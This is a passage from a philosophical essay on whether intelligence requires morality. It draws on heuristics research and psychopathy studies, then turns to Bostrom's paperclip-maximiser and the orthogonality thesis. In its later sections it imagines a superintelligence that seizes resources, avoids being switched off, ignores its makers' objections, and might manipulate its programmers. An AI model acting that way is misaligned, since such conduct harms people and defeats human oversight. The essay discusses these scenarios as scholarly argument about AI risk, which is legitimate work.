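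The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones. One example is take-the-best, which can be used to guess which of two cities has more inhabitants. Someone using it starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a top-division football team. If only one city has a team, they pick that city and ignore everything else. Otherwise they move on to the next clue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used twenty data sets to compare take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues together. On the data used to fit it, regression was right 77 per cent of the time, against 75 for take-the-best. On new cases take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68, because regression had been fitted partly to accidents in the original data.

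Suppose both people in the thermometer example take several independent readings at 2 °C and average them. With three readings, the unbiased average and the halved one have the same squared error, about 1.33. With more readings, the unbiased average has the smaller error, because averaging reduces scatter but not bias. Gigerenzer's claim is therefore strongest when data are scarce and the rule suits the problem. Even then, ignoring information may not be best. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best behaves like a statistical method with an extremely strong prior assumption, and that less extreme versions, which used all the clues but gave them less weight, often predicted better.

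Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton subtitled a 2009 paper "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences". That fairly describes take-the-best, but it doesn't excuse people who judge a dangerous car more leniently because it comes from their own country. Defending them in the same way would require evidence that their bias makes their judgements more accurate.

### True beliefs and useful ones

Natural selection favors traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, and a false belief could sometimes do this better than a true one. Evolution therefore doesn't guarantee that minds mostly track the truth.

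Suppose that a rustle in the grass comes from a snake 5 per cent of the time. Running away does an animal 1 unit of harm and a bite does 100. Staying put does 5 units of harm on average, so the animal does better if it always runs. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett point out that this caution doesn't require a false belief, because an animal that correctly believes there is a 5 per cent chance of a snake, and cares about being bitten, will run too. They look for false beliefs that evolved because holding them was itself beneficial, which excludes both cautious policies like this one and breakdowns such as delusions.

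The only candidates they accept are positive illusions, such as a somewhat inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects. A patient who overrates her chance of recovery may stick to her treatment and do better for it. How much this helps is disputed, and an illusion can be useful only if it is moderate. A man who slightly overrates his swimming may impress people, but if he greatly overrates it, he may swim out too far and drown.

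The psychologist Donald Hoffman makes a much stronger claim. In simulations and later in a mathematical argument, he and his colleagues found that creatures that perceive only how good things are for them drive out creatures that perceive the world as it is. In a simple example, pools of water have salt levels from 1 to 8, all equally common. Water in the middle of the range is healthiest, so drinking at levels 1 to 8 is worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. Each creature chooses between two randomly selected pools, and can tell only two kinds of pool apart. One creature sees whether a pool has low salt (1 to 4) or high salt (5 to 8). Both kinds are worth 2.5 on average, so it gets 2.5 on average whichever it chooses. The other sees whether a pool is good (3 to 6, worth 3.5 on average) or bad (the rest, worth 1.5). Three times out of four it has at least one good pool to choose from, so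 it gets 0.75 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 3 on average, and its descendants take over.

However, the winning creature is not mistaken, because the pools it perceives as "good" really do have a salt level between 3 and 6. It sorts the pools in a way that suits its needs, but its perception still depends on the facts. The example does show that selection need not favour perceiving things in proportion to their quantity.

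The result also depends on the creature having only one need. Suppose that half the time it needs as much salt as it can get, so a pool is then worth its salt level. On these occasions the creature that sees low and high gets 5.5 and the other gets 4.5. Overall, the first averages 4 and the second 3.75, so the first now does better. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues reported similar simulations, in which creatures with changing goals evolved more accurate perceptions. This matters especially for beliefs, because people use the same belief for many purposes. Someone who knows where the river is can use that knowledge to drink, fish, wash or avoid drowning. The more kinds of task a system has to handle, the less it can rely on perceptions suited to only one of them, which suggests that general intelligence needs more truth-tracking than a narrow mind does.

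Evolution may still have produced myside bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that verbal reasoning is mainly for arguing and persuading. A barrister who thinks only of arguments for her client is doing her job, provided that someone else argues the other side and the jury listens to both. The theory is better at explaining why people produce one-sided arguments than why they also judge headlines by which party they favour. It also assumes that listeners sometimes respond to good reasons, since otherwise nobody would gain by arguing well.

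## People with psychopathy

People with psychopathy often care very little about others, yet many do well on intelligence tests. This makes them an obvious test of whether a mind, or an intelligent mind, has to be ethical. People who judge evidence unfairly test this less directly, because they may still care a great deal about others.

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits and habits. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* lists superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulativeness, a grandiose view of oneself and impulsivity, and most researchers also regard a lack of empathy and guilt as central. The standard measure for offenders is the psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor interviews the person, reads his records and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. In North America, researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores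 at least 30 out of 40. Studies of students and the general public mostly use questionnaires about the same traits.

Several items on the checklist describe bad conduct, such as lying and committing many kinds of crime, so people with high scores are expected to behave badly. Other items describe poor planning, including impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals. But someone could reach 30 by scoring the maximum on 15 items and zero on the other five. Two people with the same score can be very different, and one of them may plan well.

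### Scores on intelligence tests

On average, psychopaths are not unusually clever, though films often portray them that way. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and psychopathy. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so people one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would score about one point below average.

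Individual studies have found similar results. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* reports on about 60 offenders who took a short test of abstract reasoning. Their scores correlated at 0.13 with egocentricity, 0.19 with callousness and 0.12 with antisocial tendencies, none of which was statistically significant. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* also found no significant association between psychopathy and intelligence in people outside prison.

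If the correlation is close to zero, callous people must be spread across nearly the whole range of scores. Someone can therefore score high on these tests while having little concern for others. But general intelligence also includes abilities the tests don't measure, such as learning from mistakes and carrying out a plan over several years. Some people with psychopathy seem to do these things badly.

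### Knowing, caring and acting

Suppose a man finds a wallet with the owner's address in it and keeps it. He may not have realised that he ought to return it. He may have realised this but felt no inclination to do so. Or he may have wanted to return it but given in to temptation because his rent was due. He acts the same way in all three cases, but he lacks moral knowledge only in the first, and the second is the only one where he has that knowledge but no inclination to act on it. He might also return the wallet just because he has noticed a camera, without caring about the owner at all.

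Some philosophers, known as internalists, doubt that the second case is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that they think a moral judgement motivates by itself, without a separate desire. If someone says that stealing is wrong but is completely unmoved, internalists typically reply that he is insincere, or that by "wrong" he means only "what other people call wrong". Psychopaths can state moral rules and break them without remorse, but they are counterexamples to internalism only if they really make the moral judgements they voice.

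### Moral and conventional rules

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began using a task to test whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. An experimenter describes one child hitting another and a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By age four, most children say hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine.

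In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated the two kinds of rule alike. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't understand what is special about moral wrongs, and some argued that we therefore shouldn't hold them responsible for what they do.

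However, if the psychopaths thought that hurting people was merely against the rules, they should have said that it would be fine with permission. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that they instead tended to say that even the conventional offences would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. Blair's explanation was that they hoped for early release and wanted to seem reformed. But the other ten offenders were locked up too, and they distinguished the two kinds of offence. So the psychopaths must have been either keener to impress or worse at guessing which answers would impress, and the second would itself suggest a gap in their understanding.

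Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of offences, told them that half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked them to identify that half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. Levy notes that prisoners who scored higher on the emotional component, which includes a lack of empathy and guilt, tended to do worse.

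The results may differ because Blair had only ten people in each group, so a few unusual participants could have made a large difference. The psychopaths in his study may also have understood the distinction but hidden that they did, in which case the new procedure revealed what they knew.

But the new procedure also made the task easier. Suppose the list has sixteen offences, and a prisoner left to himself would say that twelve of them are wrong whatever the rules. Under the new procedure he has to choose eight, so he only needs to rank the offences, not decide how many qualify.

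Levy's main objection is that the two studies also asked different questions. Blair asked people for their own view, while Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community considers wrong without agreeing that any of them are wrong. Levy thinks that psychopaths have similarly learned how other people use moral words but don't believe the judgements themselves. He predicts that psychopaths with no reason to make a good impression would deny that some moral rules are binding on them. This would be a good test of his view, but neither study carried it out.

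The task may also be a poor measure of moral understanding in general. In the task, a rule counts as moral if nobody in authority can waive it, but the rule against punching someone is surely moral, and a boxer can waive it for himself.

### Evidence from other tests

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants that used two other kinds of test. In one kind, people respond to dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge if his body would stop a train that is about to kill five people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several. In the other kind, people say which reasons matter most in a moral problem, and they score higher if they appeal to general principles rather than to self-interest or authority. Psychopathy had a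 correlation of 0.10 with lower scores, so it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores.

These effects are small, and the one from the dilemmas is hard to count as moral ignorance, because many moral philosophers would defend sacrificing one person to save five. Marshall and colleagues also discuss a study by Maaike Cima and others, in which psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as healthy people did. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

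*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found something similar among 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do in such dilemmas, but not in what they thought acceptable. Since the choices were hypothetical, this is at most evidence about motivation, not conduct.

The slogan "they know but don't care" is probably too simple. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people high in psychopathy judged physical harm much as others did but differed in how they judged frightening someone. Studies using moral dilemmas could easily overlook this difference, because most dilemmas are about deaths and injuries. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a study that asked some participants for their own view and others for society's suggested that psychopathy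 affects both personal standards and the understanding of what society considers wrong.

### Nichols's argument against rationalism

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that psychopaths are evidence against moral rationalism, the view that moral judgement comes from reason. If that view were right, people with defective moral judgement should also have some defect in their reasoning. Blair's results suggest that psychopaths' moral judgement is defective, but Nichols could find no defect in their reasoning to account for it.

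*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* reports that psychopaths seem to have no trouble working out what others think, or holding back a response, as long as the task has no emotional content. This counts against one candidate explanation, that they have difficulty seeing things from another person's point of view. Blair also found that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional rules, though many of them have trouble working out what others think. Psychopaths do have a weaker bodily response to other people's distress. Nichols therefore thinks that moral judgement depends on emotion as well as on knowing the rules.

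Nichols also asked ordinary people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking from it, which is disgusting but harms nobody. Most thought this would be wrong even if the host allowed it. This supports the idea that we treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it provokes a strong feeling.

If Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl are right that psychopaths know what is wrong, Nichols's argument starts from a defect in moral judgement that they don't have. But rationalists would then have to explain how an apparently rational person can judge that something is wrong and not be moved at all. Many rationalists, including the philosopher Michael Smith, would answer that such a person is not fully rational. It therefore matters how well psychopaths reason about what to do.

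### Kennett and Maibom on practical reasoning

Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, concludes that moral rationalism is perfectly compatible with the evidence. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning, their reasoning about what to do, is impaired. A man may be good at logic puzzles and still be unable to pursue his own aims sensibly. For example, if he wants above all to stay out of prison but steals a watch in front of a policeman, he lacks sympathy for the shopkeeper and also fails to act on his own strongest aim. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, listed the failure to follow any life plan among its signs. A rationalist can say that someone who doesn't treat his own future as a reason to act now is unlikely to treat another person's future as one.

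Experiments on punishment give this answer some support. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had people learn a sequence of correct levers by trial and error. At each step, one of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopaths learned the correct sequence about as well as others, but they were worse at avoiding the shocks. But in 1970 Frank Schmauk found that psychopaths learned to avoid mistakes well when the punishment was losing money. Perhaps the psychopaths in Lykken's study could learn from punishment but minded the shocks less.

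Attention seems to matter too. In a 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues, people could turn over up to 100 cards and stop whenever they liked. Each card won or lost them the same small sum. Nine of the first ten cards won, eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten. Someone who stopped after 50 cards would be 20 wins ahead, but someone who turned over all 100 would be 10 behind. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than others and lost more. When the game made them wait five seconds after each card and showed them their results so far, they did about as well as everyone else. This suggests that they had the capacity to reason about their losses but didn't exercise it once they were absorbed in winning.

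The offenders in *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* bet on rolls of a die. In the standard version of the game, a bet on a single number wins or loses 1,000, for an average loss of about 667, and a bet on any of four numbers wins or loses 100, for an average gain of about 33. Offenders with stronger antisocial tendencies made more of the bad bets (the correlation between these tendencies and good play was −0.35). Intelligence made no significant difference.

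One part of this result counts against the rationalist: callousness had no significant correlation with bad bets. If poor practical reasoning made people indifferent to others, the more callous offenders should have made worse bets. A sample of about 60 people is too small to rule out a modest link. But many impulsive people, such as compulsive gamblers, ruin their own plans and feel terrible about the harm they do to their families. Poor planning alone therefore doesn't explain a lack of concern for others, even if many psychopaths plan poorly.

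Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, recommends a different defence. He accepts that the psychopath's problem may be mainly emotional, but argues that responding to reasons itself involves emotions. He draws on Damasio's work on the bodily signals that help people decide. This defence fits the evidence better than the claim that psychopaths are simply bad at planning. Coates also concedes much of Nichols's view, since both agree that moral judgement or motivation needs feeling. They disagree mainly about whether to count that feeling as part of reason.

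*On Rational Amoralists* argues that calling psychopaths irrational is either false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants, the word doesn't fit all psychopaths. If it means indifferent to moral reasons, psychopaths are irrational by definition, and a rationalist can't use their irrationality to explain why they are immoral. The experiments leave room for a middle position, since many psychopaths pursue their own aims badly in some conditions. This also makes them poor examples of people who are fully rational in practical matters but have no moral concern, so they neither refute nor confirm the claim that full practical rationality requires morality. Philosophers who think that every agent is committed to morality usually argue from the nature of agency, not from cases like these.

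### A partial deficit

A psychopath who lies to get money is easy to understand. He wants the money, believes the lie will work, and acts accordingly. He has a mind by any of the standards discussed so far, and if his intelligence is normal, a mind can be intelligent without being moved by other people's interests in the way most of us are. Ordinary wrongdoers already show that good conduct isn't necessary for a mind, but most of them feel guilt or sympathy at least some of the time, so psychopathy is better evidence on whether a mind needs to care about others.

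People with psychopathy seem to keep many moral capacities, so their case doesn't show that a mind could do without such capacities altogether. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five kinds of moral concern. Those higher in psychopathy gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, which doesn't mean they gave none. But Levy reports that psychopaths score normally or nearly so on loyalty, respect for authority and purity.

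The differences between psychopaths and other people are averages over a varied group. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy were associated with opposite tendencies in moral dilemmas, so a total score can hide both. Sackris doubts that moral judgement is a distinct capacity that could be impaired by itself. If he is right, there is no single answer to whether psychopaths have it. For example, someone might recognise that theft is unfair, feel nothing when he frightens a stranger, and keep his promises to his brother.

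An intelligent person with no moral capacity would refute the claim that intelligence requires at least some. Such a person would not understand moral rules or feel any motivation to follow them, and could not learn to do either. No experiment described here identified such a person. Even the psychopaths in Blair's study, who treated every rule alike, agreed that hurting people was wrong.

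## A hypothetical superintelligence with a trivial goal

The studies of psychopathy did not identify an intelligent person who is completely indifferent to morality, but philosophers have imagined a machine that would be. In 2003, Nick Bostrom introduced the example of a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and has only one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The machine would learn metallurgy, earn money and charm the owners of steel mills if these things led to more paperclips. Once it was powerful enough, it would also make paperclips from the material in people's bodies, without hating them.

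If such a machine is possible, general intelligence doesn't require ethical conduct. A mind doesn't require it either, because the machine would have beliefs and desires in the sense used here. We could use its desire for paperclips and its beliefs about steel to predict that it would buy a mine, just as we predicted that Anna would walk to the shop.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom generalized the example into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two orthogonal axes doesn't determine its position on the other.

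Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, since all that matters is whether an agent achieves its goals in many kinds of situation. Intelligence in this sense is narrower than wisdom, which requires good aims as well as good plans. It is close to what Legg and Hutter's formula measures.

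A route planner shows why the thesis is plausible. The same software can find the way to a hospital or to a bank that the driver wants to rob, and a better map improves both routes.

Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get much done. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

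Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, which pursues whatever reward it is given about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, so he adds a second step, in which an agent with unlimited resources that wants paperclips tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would want them too. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that this designer would fail, that a human society would fail even with a million years to work on it, and that no course of training or evolution could produce the machine.

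As Armstrong says, these further claims all follow from the denial itself, so they show how strong it is without adding independent evidence against it. He also thinks a denier must say that a rich society determined to pursue the goal couldn't do so, which is hard to believe if the goal is making paperclips. If a country's survival depended on paperclips, its engineers would make a great many, but only as a means to survival. The example shows that great skill can serve a trivial goal, but not that a highly skilled agent could have such a goal as its only final goal. For that, Armstrong has to rely on the idea behind the route planner, that finding the means to an end doesn't depend on why one has the end.

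### Possible and likely

It is possible to write a chess program that always tries to lose, but few people would want one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for moving from the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible to the claim that it is likely. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial mind need not feel loyalty or care about its reputation, as members of social species often do. The post accepts this as a reason to doubt that AI is guaranteed to be moral, but it isn't evidence about what people will build. Armstrong himself says that a particular team will build the first such machines with particular goals in mind, and that the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning to them not to rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

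If a paperclip machine is possible, then intelligence does not require ethical conduct, however unlikely it is that anyone will build one. That likelihood does matter for judging how dangerous AI is.

The machine might also behave well for a while. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that even if facts can't dictate a final goal, morality may still affect how an agent pursues it. A machine that depends on its suppliers, for example, has a reason to pay them. Armstrong agrees that agents with many different goals would benefit from cooperating, but adds that they would stop once cooperation no longer served those goals.

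### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, respect the rights of others. If he is right, the paperclip machine is irrational by its own standards. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, outlines the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. I do something voluntarily for some purpose.
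2. I therefore regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, so I must hold that others ought not to take them away.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so other agents with purposes have it too.
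7. I must therefore respect the freedom and well-being of every such agent as well as my own.

The machine can accept the first four steps. It makes paperclips on purpose, and it can't make many if someone switches it off or takes away its tools. Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already argued that agents with very different final goals would all want to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and Kornai notes that this is similar to the third step.

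The fifth step is much less convincing. A chess player who needs her queen to win concludes that she ought to protect it, but not that her opponent ought to spare it. In the same way, the machine could decide that it needs electricity and fence off its power station without thinking that anyone has a duty to leave it alone.

Gewirth argues that an agent can't stop there. If I deny that I have a right to my freedom, I accept that other people may take it away. But I also hold that I must have it, so I contradict myself. This argument seems to confuse two kinds of claim. "I must have my freedom" means that I need it for my purposes, while "others may take it away" means that they have no duty not to. Both can be true, just as the chess player must keep her queen even though her opponent may take it.

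The sixth step is sounder. If being an agent gives me a right, it gives every other agent the same right. But if the machine never claims a right, this step gives it no reason to grant us one.

Other critics object to Gewirth's conclusion. Kornai quotes E. J. Bond, who complains that Gewirth turns wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence, and Kai Nielsen, who says the argument must go wrong somewhere. These reactions are understandable, but surprising conclusions are sometimes true, so it is better to find the step that fails.

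Even if the argument works, it would show only that a machine that ignored our rights was contradicting itself, not that it couldn't exist. The people who said that whales have no hair contradicted themselves and still had minds. Respect for others would then be a constitutive standard for agents, and the paperclip machine would be an agent that failed to meet it.

### Kornai's conditional guarantee

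We might expect a very intelligent machine to notice such a contradiction and remove it. Kornai hopes to use this, and proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a proof that a computer can check, though he doesn't claim the argument is sound. He thinks a successful proof would bind any machine able to follow it, whatever the machine's goals.

He compares this with mathematics. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and we can know this without knowing anything about how the machine works. But a machine that tries to kill someone may well succeed even if it is a theorem that it ought not to, because the theorem would limit only what the machine could consistently believe.

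Kornai recognises much of this difficulty. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can happily keep his old belief. He also notes that people often act against their own judgement, such as by eating cheesecake they know they shouldn't. A machine could also accept the principle but deny that humans are agents of the relevant kind, much as people have called their enemies subhuman. Kornai suggests that machines that respect the principle might outcompete and restrain those that don't, though he calls these remarks speculative.

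In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument. Such a check can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the formal version also needs a premise connecting what an agent needs with what others ought to do, and anyone who doubts the fifth step can doubt that premise.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Korsgaard, who also wants to derive morality from agency, starts from reflection instead of need. When I feel a desire, I can step back and ask whether to act on it. To answer, I need a reason, and my reasons come from how I see myself, for instance as a friend or a teacher. I could give up any one of these identities, but I couldn't act without some identity, because I am the kind of being that needs reasons. So whenever I act on a reason, I treat my own humanity, the capacity to choose my ends by reflection, as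 valuable. Korsgaard also thinks that reasons are public, meaning that yours can count for me and mine for you. I therefore have to value humanity in other people too.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, mentions a reply by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, someone who consistently aims to maximise suffering. Korsgaard can answer that Caligula gives weight to his own reasons and none to his victims', although they are of the same kind. The paperclip machine is harder for her to answer, because it need not value its own ability to choose. It could regard that ability as one more tool and scrap itself as soon as doing so would produce more paperclips. It would then have no high regard for itself, so consistency could not force it to extend such regard to us.

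The philosopher David Enoch objected to this whole strategy in a 2006 paper. Even if Korsgaard could prove that a being that doesn't value others isn't really an agent, the machine could reply that it is happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the aims that agents must have. Similarly, if a man enjoys moving chess pieces but never tries to checkmate anyone, telling him that he isn't really playing chess gives him no reason to start.

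Defenders of Korsgaard's approach, including Luca Ferrero, reply that one can stop playing chess but can't step outside agency. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, and so acting as an agent. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave an activity doesn't by itself give someone a reason to do it well. For example, a prisoner forced to play chess every day may still not care about winning.

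The reply from inescapability also works only if the same standards are both inescapable and moral. If agency requires only choosing means that suit one's ends and keeping one's plans consistent, perhaps nobody who deliberates can escape its standards, but the machine already meets them. If agency also requires valuing other people, the machine seems able to deliberate without being an agent in this sense. Korsgaard would say that a being who deliberates is committed to valuing others whether it knows it or not. But that claim depends on her argument about public reasons, which the inescapability of agency does not support.

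In any case, a shmagent that could invent new alloys and run a mining company would still be generally intelligent.

### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that machines like this would be incoherent, even leaving morality aside. His example is a machine programmed to make people happy. It concludes that the best way is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system, and does this despite their protests. Loosemore says that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this plan, so it is odd to call the machine superintelligent.

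Loosemore's main argument starts from the machine's knowledge that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be inaccurate and it has to cut its calculations short. When its makers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error, it has strong evidence that it has made a mistake. Yet it behaves as if its conclusions couldn't be wrong, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks that no intelligent system could tolerate such a conflict with what it knows about itself, and that the machine would redesign itself to remove it.

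One reply in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* is that the machine needn't think it is infallible. It would understand its makers' protests and realise that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but it wouldn't care, because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

A taxi driver who is paid by the mile might take a longer route to earn more, even though he knows that his passenger wants the shortest one. He wouldn't be confused about anything. The machine that Loosemore describes is much more like a driver who wants to reach the right station but drives on without a second thought when his passenger tells him that he is heading for the wrong one.

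Whether people's protests give the machine a reason to change its plan depends on its goal. If the goal is to make people happy in the sense its makers had in mind, the protests are good evidence that the drip won't achieve it, and ignoring them would be stupid. If the goal is only to raise dopamine levels, the protests don't count against the plan. Likewise, the paperclip machine could learn a lot about us from our objections, but not how many paperclips its plan will produce.

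Loosemore also suggests that designers could include code that makes the machine check its plans with them first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that a machine that wanted its programmers' approval might get it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore answers that a machine with this code would have to check with them before doing that. This is a good answer if the check comes before every action. It shows that someone could build a safer machine, but it doesn't rule out someone building a dangerous one.

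He is more persuasive when he argues that such a superintelligence is unlikely. He thinks that in the human brain many weak constraints influence one another, and no single explicit goal controls everything. When he wrote, there were about seven billion such minds and no general-purpose machine that worked by strict logic from stated goals. If machines can become generally intelligent only by working more like brains, few of them may end up with one overriding goal.

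### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument that superintelligence threatens humanity shifts between two senses of "intelligence". To escape our control, a machine needs general intelligence like ours, only more of it. But the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt that it holds for general intelligence, because generally intelligent beings can reflect on their goals and revise them. If someone had raised us to count grains of sand, we could come to see this as a waste of time.

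They illustrate the point with an improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would have to be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off. But then there seems to be no principled reason why it couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

That is a good reason to think that the machine could have the second thought, but not that the thought would change what it does. People usually reconsider a goal because of something else they care about. Müller and Cannon describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. They also describe a general who gives up a battle to win the war, which leaves her final goal unchanged. The paperclip machine could reflect like the general, for example by closing a factory to invest in a better one. But it has no other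 final goal that could lead it to give up paperclips.

Müller and Cannon could respond that some people revise their deepest goals, and that we can't always trace the change to another goal they already had. This may be true, but even if every superintelligence could revise its goals, some might never do so, or might replace one trivial goal with another, such as making staples instead of paperclips.

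They consider two assumptions that could rescue the usual argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. The second is that the machine might see which goals are better and still lack the motivation to pursue them. They claim that the second assumption requires discarding the orthogonality thesis. This claim seems wrong, because a machine that knew paperclips were worthless and made them anyway would combine great intelligence with a trivial goal, as the thesis allows.

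The machine would also be generally intelligent in the sense used here. It could write an excellent essay on why paperclips don't matter, and would do so if someone gave it steel to make more of them.

### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen points out that the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, would snap as soon as anyone used it, or could never be used because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips. A programmer can't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

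It isn't obvious how a machine could learn a final goal. If it adjusts the goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which was the real final goal all along. If it adjusts the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He answers that the machine could try to make all its beliefs and goals fit together, while keeping every one of them open to revision. He thinks people do this too. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and good company over money, we say that he has both changed his values and improved them.

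Petersen argues that this kind of coherence leads towards ethics, because a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and Sharon Street describes a similar woman, Hortense. She books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her there. A sensible planner avoids such conflicts with itself. A machine that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it will cooperate with both.

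Petersen then extends the idea backwards to the machine's makers. The machine will see itself as continuing the aims they had when they built it. Those aims are connected with other people's, so to work out its own goal the machine will have to make everyone's goals fit together as well as it can. Petersen thinks that doing this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning. The machine would end up making useful paperclips for people who want them.

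The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's goal back to its makers' purposes. A woman may know that her parents had her because they wanted a dentist in the family and still decide to become a plumber. The machine has more reason than she does to consult its makers, since it isn't sure what they meant by "paperclip". But it could ask whether staples count without caring whether its makers live, just as the taxi driver could ask for an address without caring whether his passenger was late.

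Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument needs several claims to be true together. For example, if it needed six independent claims and each were 82 per cent likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 30 per cent.

Petersen also admits an exception, which matters more here than his estimate. If someone described a paperclip exactly, with a particular alloy, shape and range of sizes, the machine would have no final goal left to learn, and his argument wouldn't apply. He is somewhat inclined to think that a goal this simple couldn't support real intelligence, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. If such a goal could, at least one kind of superintelligence could be completely unethical.

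### Moral facts and motivation

More intelligent people tend to learn more about most things, so one might expect them to learn more about morality too. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a summary of his paper on the question, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong's list of scientists who behaved badly includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics. Even if such exceptions are rare, nearly all human beings start life with some capacity for sympathy, so the pattern is little evidence of how a machine that starts with none would behave.

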